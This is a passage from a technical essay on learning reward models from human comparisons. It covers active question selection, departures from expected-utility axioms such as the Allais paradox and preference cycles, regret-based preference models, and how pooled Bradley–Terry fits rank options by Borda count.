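The weights add up to 1, so they can vary in only m − 1 directions. If the remaining range in each direction is at most 2ε/√(m − 1) long, the centre of the resulting box lies within ε of the true weights. Reaching this accuracy takes on the order of m ln(√m/ε) questions. With ten features and ε = 0.01, exact halving takes at most 72 questions. The running example has one direction, and the constructed options are B and a guess whose chance of being right is the midpoint of the interval.

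Marketing researchers have used similar ideas in questionnaires. Chen and Liu describe methods by Toubia and colleagues that choose each question to shrink the set of utility functions that fit the earlier answers. These methods also assume that people answer consistently.

### Asking a user who makes mistakes

Plain halving fails badly with a noisy user. At a noise scale of 1, the user in the running example has a 38% chance of wrongly answering the first question, which compares B with a 50% guess. The interval then runs from 0.5 to 1, which excludes the true value, and no later question can widen it. Even if every later answer is right, the estimate settles near 0.5.

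Ge and colleagues' remedy is to repeat each question and take the majority answer. If the vote is too close to call, the algorithm stops searching in that direction, because a close vote means that the weights lie near the plane it is testing. For a 50% guess against B, the majority of about 40 answers is right with 95% confidence. Reaching the same confidence takes about 12,000 answers when the guess's chance of being right is only 0.01 from the tie.

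With m features, the closest questions have utility differences of about ε/√m, so each must be repeated on the order of m/ε² times. Multiplying by the number of questions gives a total of order m²/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. Ge and colleagues give a smaller total for logistic noise, of order √m/ε, but it does not follow from their own bound on the repeats. The m²/ε² total is polynomial, but a likelihood fit to random pairs needs only about m/ε² comparisons if the pairs vary well in every direction. Repeated questions are still useful because they don't depend on random pairs happening to vary well, or on an exact formula for the noise. The developer only needs to know how far above 50% the user's accuracy is at the smallest difference that matters.

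For a single unknown such as B's utility, repeating is unnecessary. Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro described a simpler kind of rule in 1951. After the nth answer, the developer lowers the guess's chance of being right by 1/n if the user chose the guess, and raises it by 1/n if the user chose B, keeping it between 0 and 1. The chance moves towards the point where the user picks each option half the time, which is B's utility under any symmetric link. The table compares this rule with the two methods from earlier sections that use random questions, for a user with logistic noise of scale 1.

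| Method | Must know the link? | Answers for an average error of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions, fewest contradictions | No | About 1,000,000 |
| Random questions, likelihood fit | Yes | About 17,000 |
| Robbins–Monro rule | No | About 13,000 |

So choosing questions can replace knowledge of the noise. It adds much less for a developer who already has that knowledge. Asking only about near-ties is the best possible plan for the likelihood fit, and it reduces the 17,000 by about a third. Most of the spectacular advantage in the error-free case disappears once answers near the tie are close to random. (The rule also becomes slow for a very noisy user, with a noise scale above 3, because steps of 1/n are then too small.)

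### Experimental design for reward models

A reward model has thousands of parameters, and developers usually choose questions from a pool of generated answers instead of constructing them. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply a standard tool from statistics, the Fisher information matrix, to the last layer of the network. For n comparisons with feature differences z_k, it is

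$$\mathcal{I} = \sum_{k=1}^n p_k(1-p_k)\, z_k z_k^{\top},$$

where p_k is the probability that the first answer wins. With enough data, the inverse of this matrix approximates the covariance of the errors in the estimated weights.

In the formula, the factor p(1 − p) is largest for a tie, while z zᵀ grows with the difference between the answers. The best questions therefore lie between near-ties and comparisons whose outcome is almost certain. This matches the previous section, where a gap of 2.4 noise units took the fewest comparisons to measure.

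In a D-optimal design, the developer picks the questions that maximize the determinant of this matrix, which minimizes the region of plausible weights. Since the p_k depend on the unknown weights, the developer plugs in the current estimates and updates them after each batch. Shen and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing questions on two datasets from Anthropic, using answers from three language models and taking all the labels from existing reward models. The two D-optimal versions needed the fewest labels to learn to rank answers and gave the most stable results. Small batches with frequent retraining worked better than large ones.

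All eight methods also improved when the pool included pairs of answers to different prompts. Such pairs can determine the constant for each prompt, which same-prompt comparisons leave free. But a reward model can make cross-prompt comparisons more easily than a person, who would have to decide, say, whether a good poem is better than good tax advice.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that D-optimal designs waste questions if the developer only wants to know which answer in each pair is better. Once a confidence interval for the difference lies entirely above zero, its width no longer matters. Their greedy method asks about the pair with the largest value of

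$$\text{interval half-width} - |\text{estimated difference}|,$$

which is how much the interval must shrink before it excludes zero.

Zhao and Jun give an example with d separate pairs, one for each feature. The options differ in utility by 1 in every pair except one, where they differ by a small amount ε. A method that reduces the uncertainty about every pair equally needs on the order of d/ε² answers, because it asks about the easy pairs as often as the hard one. The greedy method needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 200 answers instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. On pairs that people had already judged for Anthropic, the greedy method predicted held-out choices more accurately than five alternatives. Zhao and Jun do not report how many labels this saved.

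Most of the remaining effort in the example goes into a pair whose order hardly matters to the user, so the earlier objection to counting near-ties applies here. A developer who would tolerate a loss of 0.1 could stop after the first hundred or so answers. Near-ties are worth resolving when one option is a gamble, because the point where the user switches between B and a guess determines B's utility, which affects many other decisions.

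### Measured savings

The largest reported savings come from *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, by Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind. They trained a language model with nine billion parameters on simulated choices. For each prompt, the model generated 16 answers. An ensemble of 100 small networks then predicted the outcome of every possible comparison, and the algorithm asked about the pair on which the predictions varied most. In one example, the task was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The algorithm chose to compare "positive" with "Neutral". It avoided comparing "Positive" with "Positive sentiment", because that pair is close to a tie but the result would be uninformative.

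With fewer than 20,000 choices, this method matched ordinary RLHF with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold saving at a million choices by extending the fitted curves well beyond the data. The tenfold saving was measured, but only part of it comes from choosing pairs. The new method also updates both models after every batch of 64 choices, so the choices compare answers from the current model, while the ordinary method collects all its comparisons at the start. The simulated choices also came from a Bradley–Terry model, the same model the algorithm assumes.

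*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) uses the same comparisons to train reward models and for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO gave better results with 5,000 to 10,000 chosen pairs than with 60,000 random ones. The reduction was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 chosen pairs to match the full set without active selection.

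The best methods for both uses picked pairs with a large predicted gap in quality. Two well-known methods that search for the best answers trained worse reward models than random selection did, because they kept comparing one good answer with another. These results need not contradict Zhao and Jun's advice to concentrate on uncertain pairs, because Melikidze and colleagues had a different goal and tested their reward models on a general benchmark rather than on the pairs in the pool. A language model supplied the labels by rating each answer separately, and such ratings may be least reliable when two answers are almost equally good.

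Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found that active selection gave no significant gain in win rate over random pairs during DPO training in which the language model keeps generating new answers. Their method selects prompts with high uncertainty, then pairs of answers with large predicted gaps. Each training cycle took about 20 times as long as with random pairs. They suggest that fresh answers from the current model are already informative enough. Active selection did protect one small model from occasional collapses in its general abilities. The experiments cover only one selection method and models with up to seven billion parameters.

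Human answers may be the hardest test for active methods. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) presents an active method that learns mostly from simulated choices in control tasks. With labels from crowd workers, no active method in the paper beat its random counterpart. Those labels came from several people with different preferences, whereas the methods assume a single consistent source. The large reductions in the number of comparisons needed therefore come from simulated judges, and it is not yet clear how much would remain with real ones.

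### Questions that people can answer

Ge and colleagues' guarantee for recovering weights holds only if the developer can construct an option with any desired features. If the features are a language model's internal numbers, there may be no text that has them, or the text may be gibberish. To the common objection that people cannot interpret synthetic questions, Ge and colleagues reply that researchers have generated useful artificial texts for training text classifiers. But the algorithm needs more than that, because it must have two readable answers that differ in one exact direction.

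Choosing from a pool of real answers avoids gibberish but loses the guarantee, because the pool may contain no pair that cuts the remaining weights in half. Ge and colleagues point out that active learning dramatically reduces the number of labels needed to learn a single threshold, but for planes in many dimensions it does not in general reduce the number by more than a constant factor.

Even in the simplest example, few people could feel a difference between the ninth question about B, which offers a guess with a 33.4% chance of being right, and the tenth, which offers 33.3%. Repeating a question is also less useful than the theory assumes, because people remember their earlier answers, as Davidson and Marschak found in their pilot study, and repeating a remembered answer adds no information. The developer can instead vary the topic of the question while keeping the chances the same, provided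 that the user's utilities do not change with the topic.

### Questions chosen under a wrong model

When a developer uses a model to choose the questions, those questions may fail to reveal an error in the model. Take the earlier case in which the noise scale differs between pairs, so that the Bradley–Terry fit gives A, B and C scores of 3, 2 and 0 instead of the true 3, 1 and 0. Suppose the developer now plans more questions of four kinds: the three pairs of sure outcomes, and B against a coin flip between A and C.

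Under the fitted scores, the D-optimal plan compares A with B in half the questions and B with C in the other half. It leaves out the coin flip because, under the fitted model, that question would add less information about the scores. But the coin flip is the only one of the four questions that would reveal the mistake. The user keeps choosing A over B 73% of the time and B over C 88% of the time, exactly as predicted, so the developer becomes increasingly confident in scores that rank B above a gamble the user prefers.

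If the developer chose at random among the same four kinds of question, about 100 of the first 400 would be the coin flip, enough to expose the error. A sensible precaution is therefore to reserve a share of the questions for random pairs and for gambles, even if the current model would select others. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, a 2025 paper on active learning with misspecified models, is about this problem. The experiments with simulated Bradley–Terry choices cannot show how serious the problem is, because the model that chose the questions had the right form from the start.

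## What if a person's choices do not fit expected utility?

Most of the guarantees so far apply to a person who has a utility function and sometimes answers wrongly. If someone's underlying preferences violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, no such function exists, but the fitting procedure still returns scores. It is hard to tell how many people have such preferences, because an expected-utility maximiser who makes mistakes also gives contradictory answers.

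### Asking the same question twice

Chen and Liu cite an agreement rate of 75–85% for repeated risky choices and credit it to Hey (2001), *Does Repetition Improve Consistency?*, in which people made the same set of choices five times. The noise in their choices faded with repetition for some people and stayed high for others. The 75–85% figure is doubtful for that experiment, because Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, put the agreement between Hey's successive rounds at 89.8%. Their own two experiments fall within Chen and Liu's range. In the first, 155 people answered 47 questions four times each and agreed with themselves 80.7% of the time. In the second, 28 people answered 72 questions twelve times over a week and agreed with themselves 76.0% of the time.

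If people picked the worse option equally often on every question, 80.7% agreement would mean an error rate of about 11%. The user in the running example chooses A (a correct answer) over B ("I don't know") 73% of the time, B over C (a wrong answer) 88% of the time, and A over C 95% of the time. That user would repeat an answer 77% of the time on average, which is about as consistent as real participants.

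Practice made the participants' choices more consistent, but it did not bring them closer to expected value or reliably change how well they fit expected utility. In the first experiment, participants increasingly picked whichever gamble had the smaller chance of the worst outcome. A developer therefore can't conclude that answers are converging on a utility function just because they become less noisy over a long session.

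Some of the inconsistency is deliberate. Agranov and Ortoleva (2022) review experiments on this in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*. In one of their own, they told participants that the same question would come up several times in a row, and 71% still changed their answer at least once. In the same experiment, 29% paid to have a coin decide for them. An expected-utility maximiser never strictly prefers a coin flip between two options to the better of the two.

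Agranov and Ortoleva also found that people varied their answers almost only on questions where neither option was clearly better, and that differences in expected utility explained little of the variation. This is a problem for the Bradley–Terry model, which infers utility differences from that variation. There is still some relationship, since Spicer and colleagues found more agreement on questions where the two gambles' expected values were further apart.

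### Completeness and continuity

Finding B's utility by indifference assumes that the user switches from B to a guess at a single chance of a correct answer. In another experiment that Agranov and Ortoleva describe, people compared a sure sum with an even chance of $20 or nothing, and could choose the probability of receiving each. On average, they wanted to randomise for every sure sum between $5.30 and $12. Someone who was indifferent at $5.30 would take a sure $6 rather than randomise. A range this wide suggests either that people cannot compare the options or that they like mixtures for their own sake, and expected utility allows neither.

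In *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) tested several axioms on the same people. They asked 308 people in Britain and Germany to choose from 15 menus of two to four lotteries. Each person saw every menu five times, without feedback. Participants could postpone a choice, but risked a fee of 50 pence or cents if they did.

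| Share of participants who | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fit expected utility on all 15 menus | 24% | 40% |
| Violated independence | 32% | 25% |
| Violated transitivity | 25% | 12% |
| Postponed at least one choice | 16% | 15% |

Expected utility fitted all 75 choices for only 17% of participants, even if we count different answers to the same question as indifference. Some participants were willing to risk a fee, which suggests that they found some lotteries hard to compare, and practice did not change that.

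No finite set of choices can refute continuity. Suppose a user prefers B to a guess with a 99.9% chance of being right. If a right answer (A) has utility 1 and a wrong answer (C) has utility 0, the guess has an expected utility of 0.999, so any utility for B above 0.999 explains the choice.

### Independence and the Allais paradox

The French economist Maurice Allais proposed the best-known counterexample to independence in 1953. In the running example, suppose a cautious user prefers a sure B to a lottery with a 10% chance of A, an 89% chance of B and a 1% chance of C. When C replaces an 89% chance of B in both options, the user must choose between an 11% chance of B and a 10% chance of A, with C otherwise, and prefers the chance of A. If u(C) = 0 and u(A) = 1, the first choice requires 0.11 u(B) > 0.10 and the second requires 0.11 u(B) < 0.10, so no value of u(B) is consistent with both.

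In a related pattern, the common-ratio effect, the user prefers a sure B to an 80% chance of A, but prefers a 20% chance of A to a 25% chance of B. The second pair of options is the first with both probabilities divided by four. Again, no value of u(B) fits both choices, because the first requires it to be above 0.8 and the second requires it to be below 0.8.

These patterns are less universal than their fame suggests. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, collected 81 experiments and call the paradox "a fragile empirical finding". It is likely to appear when payoffs are large and hypothetical and the middle outcome is nearly as good as the best one. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, give the counts:

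| Pattern | Experimental designs | Found | Absent | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allais paradox | 81 | 38 | 27 | 16 |
| Common-ratio effect | 143 | 85 | 43 | 15 |

Noise alone can also produce the common-ratio effect. Suppose a user follows expected utility, prefers a sure B to an 80% chance of A, and chooses B 80% of the time. Dividing all the chances by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four. With additive logistic noise of the same scale, the user then chooses a 25% chance of B over a 20% chance of A only 59% of the time. In 33% of such pairs of questions, the user picks B first and the chance of A second, which is the common-ratio pattern. The opposite switch happens only 12% of the time. This imbalance looks like a systematic violation of independence, even though the user's preferences satisfy the axiom.

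Noise could also explain Dohmen and Gerasimou's figures. They tested independence by halving the chances of winning in one pair of lotteries to make a second pair. A noisy expected-utility maximiser who faced the first pair twice might make the same choice both times in 80% of cases. That person would contradict independence in almost a third of cases, which is about the rate in the first round.

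*Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2024) tries to remove this ambiguity with paired valuations, in which people state amounts instead of choosing between gambles. It finds no evidence of a systematic common-ratio preference among 900 participants. *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) objects that such valuation tests are themselves biased and have little predictive power under standard expected-utility assumptions. It proposes a stronger version of the paired-choice test and proves that this version avoids the bias.

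Asking one person both questions many times can distinguish the two explanations. If a user takes the sure B more than half the time in the first question and the chance of A more than half the time in the second, symmetric noise cannot be the reason, because it never makes the worse option the more frequent choice. Most experiments instead ask many people once or twice.

Large datasets have the same limitation. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected choices on nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles. The most accurate models let the value of an outcome or a probability depend on the other gamble on offer, which is inconsistent with expected utility. But these models predict the share of people who choose each gamble, so they may not describe how any single person chooses.

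### A cycle of preferences

Suppose a user chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 70% of the time. This could happen if each pair draws attention to a different feature. The user might choose A over B for its content, B over C for its honesty, and C over A because C, though wrong, is shorter and more confident.

If the developer asks about each pair 100 times, every outcome wins 70 comparisons against one alternative and 30 against the other, for a total of 100 wins. The Bradley–Terry fit matches these totals, so it gives all three outcomes the same score. It then predicts 50% for every pair, even though the user consistently favours one outcome in each pair 70% of the time.

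Now suppose the developer never asks about C against A. The log-odds for each of the other two pairs are ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, so the scores are 1.69 for A, 0.85 for B and 0 for C. These scores reproduce both observed choice rates exactly, but they predict that the user will choose A over C 84% of the time, when the true figure is 30%. The ranking also depends on which pair the developer leaves out. If it had been A against B, the same user would have appeared to rank B above C above A.

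Occasionally asking people to compare C with A doesn't help much, because the fit weights each pair by how often it appears. If that comparison appears a tenth as often as each of the others, the gaps between neighbouring scores shrink only from 0.85 to 0.63. To detect cycles, a developer needs to ask about all three pairs in at least some triples and look at each pair's choice rate separately.

Stable cycles as strong as this seem uncommon in choices between monetary lotteries. In Dohmen and Gerasimou's experiment, nobody chose one lottery over a second, the second over a third and the third over the first every time. Across the five rounds, 90% of participants satisfied weak stochastic transitivity, meaning that if they chose lottery p over q and q over r at least half the time each, they also chose p over r at least half the time. Some of the other 10% may have failed by chance, since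 each pair came up only five times. Chatbot answers differ in more ways than sums of money do, so cycles could be more common in choices between chatbot answers.

### Judging decisions instead of results

People may also seem inconsistent because the developer has misunderstood what they are judging. In robotics and games, developers often show people two short segments of behaviour and ask which is better. They usually assume that people compare each segment's total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how far each segment departs from good decisions.

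The paper illustrates the difference with two segments of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, the car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first segment has the higher total reward so far, because the scrape reduces the reward in the second, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

Let segment τ consist of states s_t and actions a_t, with reward r_t at each step. The usual model uses the partial return, R(τ) = Σ r_t, and sets

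$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\big(R(\tau_1) - R(\tau_2)\big).$$

Write V\*(s) for the expected total reward from state s onwards if all later decisions are the best possible, and Q\*(s, a) for the same quantity if the next action is a. The regret of a segment adds up what each action gave away:

$$\mathrm{regret}(\tau) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big], \qquad P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\big(\mathrm{regret}(\tau_2) - \mathrm{regret}(\tau_1)\big).$$

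When each action has only one possible result, a segment's regret equals V\* at its start minus the sum of its partial return and V\* at its end. Unlike partial return, the regret model therefore accounts for where the segment leaves the car.

When chance is involved, the regret model scores a decision by its expected utility relative to the best available option, regardless of how it turns out. Suppose the system's guess has an even chance of being right. For the user with utilities 3, 1 and 0, guessing is worth 1.5 and B is worth 1, so guessing has zero regret and B has a regret of 0.5. A user who knows the odds and judges by regret will choose a guess that turned out wrong over B 62% of the time, and will be indifferent between a wrong guess and a right one. If the developer treats these choices as comparisons of outcomes, the reward model will score C as high as A.

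Interpreted correctly, the same choices are between a gamble and a sure outcome, so they give information about the spacing between utilities. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a risky action has equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10, and a safe action gives 0. Under partial return, error-free answers are the same whether the prize is 9 or 11, but the risky action is worth taking only when it is 11.

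Partial return has another weakness in tasks that can end early. People compare segments of equal length, so adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change any choice probability. But if the reward is -1 for each step until the system reaches a goal, adding 2 makes it +1, and the best policy becomes avoiding the goal for as long as possible.

Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model avoids both problems. Suppose people judge by regret, with or without noise, and the developer has unlimited answers about every pair of segments of some fixed length. Then any reward function that fits best has the same optimal policies as the true one. A segment has zero regret if every action in it is optimal and positive regret otherwise, so the top-ranked segments show which actions are optimal in each state. This guarantee is weaker than recovering the person's ranking of lotteries.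 In the prize example, error-free answers show that the prize is above 10, but not whether it is 11 or 50.

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught participants to drive a delivery van on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and roads, coins and roadblocks had small costs or benefits. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. Excluding people who had misunderstood the task left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

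| Model | Average test loss | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The last column converts each loss into a (geometric) average probability. Regret predicts better, but both models leave most of the variation in people's answers unexplained. Reward functions learned with the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often when there were few comparisons. With several hundred or more, both models always did well. This test favored partial return, because the researchers had collected a second batch of pairs only to help that model. Without those pairs, the partial return model produced driving worse than random.

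The regret model also makes a demanding assumption, that people can recognise good decisions. Knox and colleagues deliberately chose a task in which the best route was hard to see, and the model still performed better. But they had told the participants the true rewards, and a user judging medical advice may not know which answer was a sensible choice given the uncertainty.

In a follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (2023), several of the same researchers ask what happens if people judge by regret but developers fit a partial-return model. For segments of one step, the fitted score approximates Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), up to a constant. This score already accounts for the future, so a system can pick the highest-scoring action in each state without adding up scores over time. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna and colleagues, 2023) uses the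 regret model to train a policy directly from comparisons, with no separate reward model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead tried to make people's answers fit a chosen model. They trained people in the model, displayed the relevant quantities or reworded the question, and each method moved answers towards that model.

### Giving up a single score

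One response to cycles is to stop looking for a utility function. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, allow any pattern of choice probabilities and look for a policy that no other policy beats on average. This policy, the von Neumann winner π\*, satisfies

$$\sum_{y,\,y'} \pi^*(y)\,\pi'(y')\,P(y \succ y') \ \ge\ \tfrac12 \quad \text{for every policy } \pi'.$$

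Such a policy always exists. In a game where two players each submit a policy, the player whose answer the user chooses gets a point. The game treats both players alike, so by von Neumann's minimax theorem each has a strategy that wins at least half the time on average, whatever the other player submits. Wang, Liu and Jin show how to find such a policy with existing methods for learning to play games.

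For the user with the 70% cycle, the winner gives A, B and C a third of the time each. Against any fixed answer, it wins (50% + 70% + 30%)/3 = 50% of the time. Any pair missing from the data leaves a gap in the table of probabilities, so the ranking no longer depends on which pairs happened to be sampled. The drawback is that the system gives wrong answers a third of the time, and the user may not regard that mixture as a good compromise.

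Like the win rates discussed earlier, the method can also misrank gambles. The original user, whose choices contain no cycle, prefers an even guess to a sure B. But the guess beats B with probability (73% + 12%)/2 = 42.5%, so when the system chooses between the two, the von Neumann winner is B.

### Giving up independence

Another response keeps a utility for each outcome but does not require weighting it by its probability. In rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory, if C has utility 0, a guess with chance p of being right is worth w(p)u(A), where w is an increasing function that typically overweights small chances and underweights large ones. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated a curve in 1992 that gives chances of 80%, 25% and 20% weights of about 0.61, 0.29 and 0.26. If A has utility 1 and B has utility 0.7, this curve reproduces the common-ratio effect, because a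 sure B beats an 80% chance of A (0.7 against 0.61) but a 20% chance of A beats a 25% chance of B (0.26 against 0.20).

With such a model, a policy's value is no longer its average score, so the usual training objective does not apply. The developer has to learn w as well as u, which requires answers about gambles with many different probabilities.

The best policy can also depend on when the user judges it. Suppose a fault blocks three quarters of all responses, leaving the user with nothing useful, which is as bad as C. Before knowing whether the fault will occur, the user wants the system to guess, because they prefer a 20% chance of A to a 25% chance of B. Once they know there is no fault, the same user wants the system to answer "I don't know". The developer has to decide which judgment to follow.

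It is also unclear which alternative to adopt. *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of departure from independence over a range of probabilities and payoffs. It found regularities that no prominent model explains, and proposed a new model.

### Correcting the person

The remaining option is to treat the axioms as a standard and violations as mistakes that people would want to fix. The main evidence comes from studies in which people could reconsider their choices. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, argue that "untutored" choices may reflect mistakes. They showed students which of their hypothetical retirement investments conflicted with the axioms and let them revise their answers. On average, the revised choices were more consistent with nearly all of the axioms. Dohmen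 and Gerasimou's participants also became more consistent, without any prompting.

Cyclic preferences can also lose a user money. A user who prefers answer A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a cent for each improvement, can swap A for C, C for B and B for A, and end up with the original answer and three cents less. A system that acted on these preferences would serve the user badly. But a developer who fits a Bradley–Terry model to the cycle overrides the user's preferences too, because the model either gives all three answers equal scores or ranks them in a way that depends on how often each pair was compared. Showing users the conflict at least lets them decide how to resolve it.

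One argument against correcting people's choices is that mistakes are hard to recognise. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods for recognising them: identifying specific misconceptions, asking how confident people are, and checking whether the same pattern appears in a related task where it is objectively wrong. In the paper's experiments on risky choice, the methods differ in which choices they classify as improvable and which attitudes to risk they treat as legitimate. The utilities a developer infers after correction would therefore depend partly on the method used.

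The axioms also don't determine which answer to change. The rankings A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B each contradict 130 of the user's 300 choices in the cycle. All three are transitive, but each puts a different outcome first. If users resolve the conflict themselves, their answers may depend on how the developer presents it, as the experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest. A reward model fitted to those answers could then reflect the developer's influence.

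A further objection to independence is that violations may reflect something the person cares about. A user may value the certainty of never getting a wrong answer, over and above the small reduction in the probability of one. A defender of expected utility can reply that "a wrong answer when a safe one was available" is a different outcome from an ordinary wrong answer and should have its own utility. But if we can redescribe outcomes whenever a choice looks inconsistent, the axioms no longer rule out any choices.

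These objections are weaker against correcting cycles than against correcting attitudes to risk. With practice alone, the share of Dohmen and Gerasimou's participants who violated transitivity fell by half, while violations of independence fell by less than a quarter. So it is reasonable to show users a cycle and ask them to resolve it. If a user still prefers the sure answer after seeing that it conflicts with independence, the developer has much weaker grounds for overruling that preference.

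## What does one utility function mean for many people?

Reward models usually learn from comparisons made by many annotators, who may be workers or users, and each annotator makes only a few of the comparisons. The model's input doesn't include who made each comparison. The model gives each response a single score, even if the annotators disagree about it. In general, this score is not the average of the annotators' utilities.

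Suppose a patient asks a chatbot how long people with their illness usually live. Among users who might ask this, 60% prefer the correct answer (A) to "I don't know" (B) by 1 unit of utility. The other 40% would rather not know, and they prefer B by 10 units. The average difference is 0.6 · 1 − 0.4 · 10 = −3.4, so B has the higher average utility. If nobody makes mistakes, A wins 60% of the comparisons and the model ranks A first. If everybody has logistic noise of scale 1, A's share is

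$$0.6\,\sigma(1) + 0.4\,\sigma(-10) \approx 0.44,$$

and the model ranks B first. People with mild preferences often choose the option they like less, while people with strong preferences hardly ever do, so noise costs A many votes and B almost none. The ranking flips at a noise scale of about 0.62, although nobody's utilities have changed. Even when B comes first, its lead is far too small: a 44% share gives a score difference of 0.25, and the true average difference is 3.4.

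### The Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove what the pooled fit ranks by. For m options, let P(a ≻ b) be the share of all choices between a and b that favour a, and set P(a ≻ a) = ½. The Borda count of an option is its average share,

$$BC(a) = \frac1m \sum_b P(a \succ b).$$

If annotators compare all pairs equally often and every option has its own score, then with unlimited data the Bradley–Terry scores rank the options in the same order as their Borda counts.

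The proof is short. The fit is finished when every option's predicted wins equal its actual wins, as an earlier section showed, so

$$\sum_b \sigma(r_a - r_b) = m\,BC(a) \quad \text{for every option } a.$$

The left side is the function G(t) = Σ_b σ(t − r_b) evaluated at t = r_a. G is increasing and is the same for every option, so an option with a higher score always has a higher Borda count. A penalty on the squared scores adds another increasing term, so the conclusion still holds.

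Borda's voting rule gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks a rival below it. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the rule with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins even though most people like blue best. Without green on the list, blue would beat red by three votes to two. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the rule also rewards dishonesty. If the three supporters of blue pretend to like red least, red drops to 4 points and blue wins.

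When developers draw both answers in a pair independently from some distribution, the Borda count weights each opponent by how often it appears. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a small change in these weights reverses the ranking. Half the users value three answers at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half value them at 3, 9 and 4, so the second answer has the highest average utility. If the third answer makes up 2% of the sampled answers and the other two are equally common, the fitted model ranks the second answer above the first. At 4%, it ranks the first above the second. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because the weights depend on how developers sample the answers.

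### When the ranking matches average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a sufficient condition for the rankings by average utility and by Borda count to agree. Each person's utility for an option can be written as the option's average utility plus a personal deviation. The condition is that these deviations are independent across options and follow the same distribution for every option, and that this distribution meets a technical requirement, which normal and uniform distributions satisfy. The difference between two deviations is then symmetric around zero, so the option with the higher average utility wins more than half of the direct comparisons between the two. It also does at least as well as the other option against every third option, so it has the higher Borda count.

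This guarantees the order of the averages but not their spacing. The spacing is also correct if the deviations follow a Gumbel distribution and people choose without error, because the pooled choices then fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

The condition fails in the patient example because the difference between A and B is +1 for some people and −10 for others, which is far from symmetric. More generally, it fails whenever people fall into groups with shared tastes.

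Agreement between the majority and the average isn't enough either. In another example from the same paper, 60% of people value option a at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Option b is valued at 3 by 90% of people and at 1 by the other 10%, all of whom value a at 0. Everyone values option c at 2. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and in every pair a majority chooses the option with the higher average. But b beats c 90% of the time and a beats c only 60%, so b has the highest Borda count.

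Anonymous comparisons do not, in general, contain enough information to determine which option has the higher average utility, so a better fitting procedure cannot solve the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two populations in which everyone always chooses the option they prefer. In the first, half the people prefer b to a by 3 and half prefer a to b by 1. In the second, half prefer b by 1 and half prefer a by 3. Both populations split evenly between a and b, but average utility is higher for b in the first and for a in the second.

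Even a developer who knows the noise distribution can't always tell from the overall split of choices which option has the higher average utility. Suppose the noise is logistic with scale 1, 68.4% of people prefer A to B by 1, and 31.6% prefer B to A by 10. Their choices split 50–50, but average utility is about 2.5 higher for B. Swapping A and B gives a population whose choices also split 50–50 but whose average utility is about 2.5 higher for A.

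### Tastes that go together

Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, study what comparisons reveal about such groups. They assume that people's utilities follow a multivariate normal distribution, with a mean for each option and a covariance for each pair of options. The share of people who choose i over j is then

$$P(i \succ j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\bar u_i - \bar u_j}{d_{ij}}\right),$$

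where ū is the average utility and d_ij is the standard deviation, across people, of the difference in utility between i and j. If people who like i also tend to like j, d_ij is small. It has the same role as the pair-specific noise scale that earlier caused the Bradley–Terry fit to misrank gambles, so differences in taste can cause that failure even if nobody makes a mistake.

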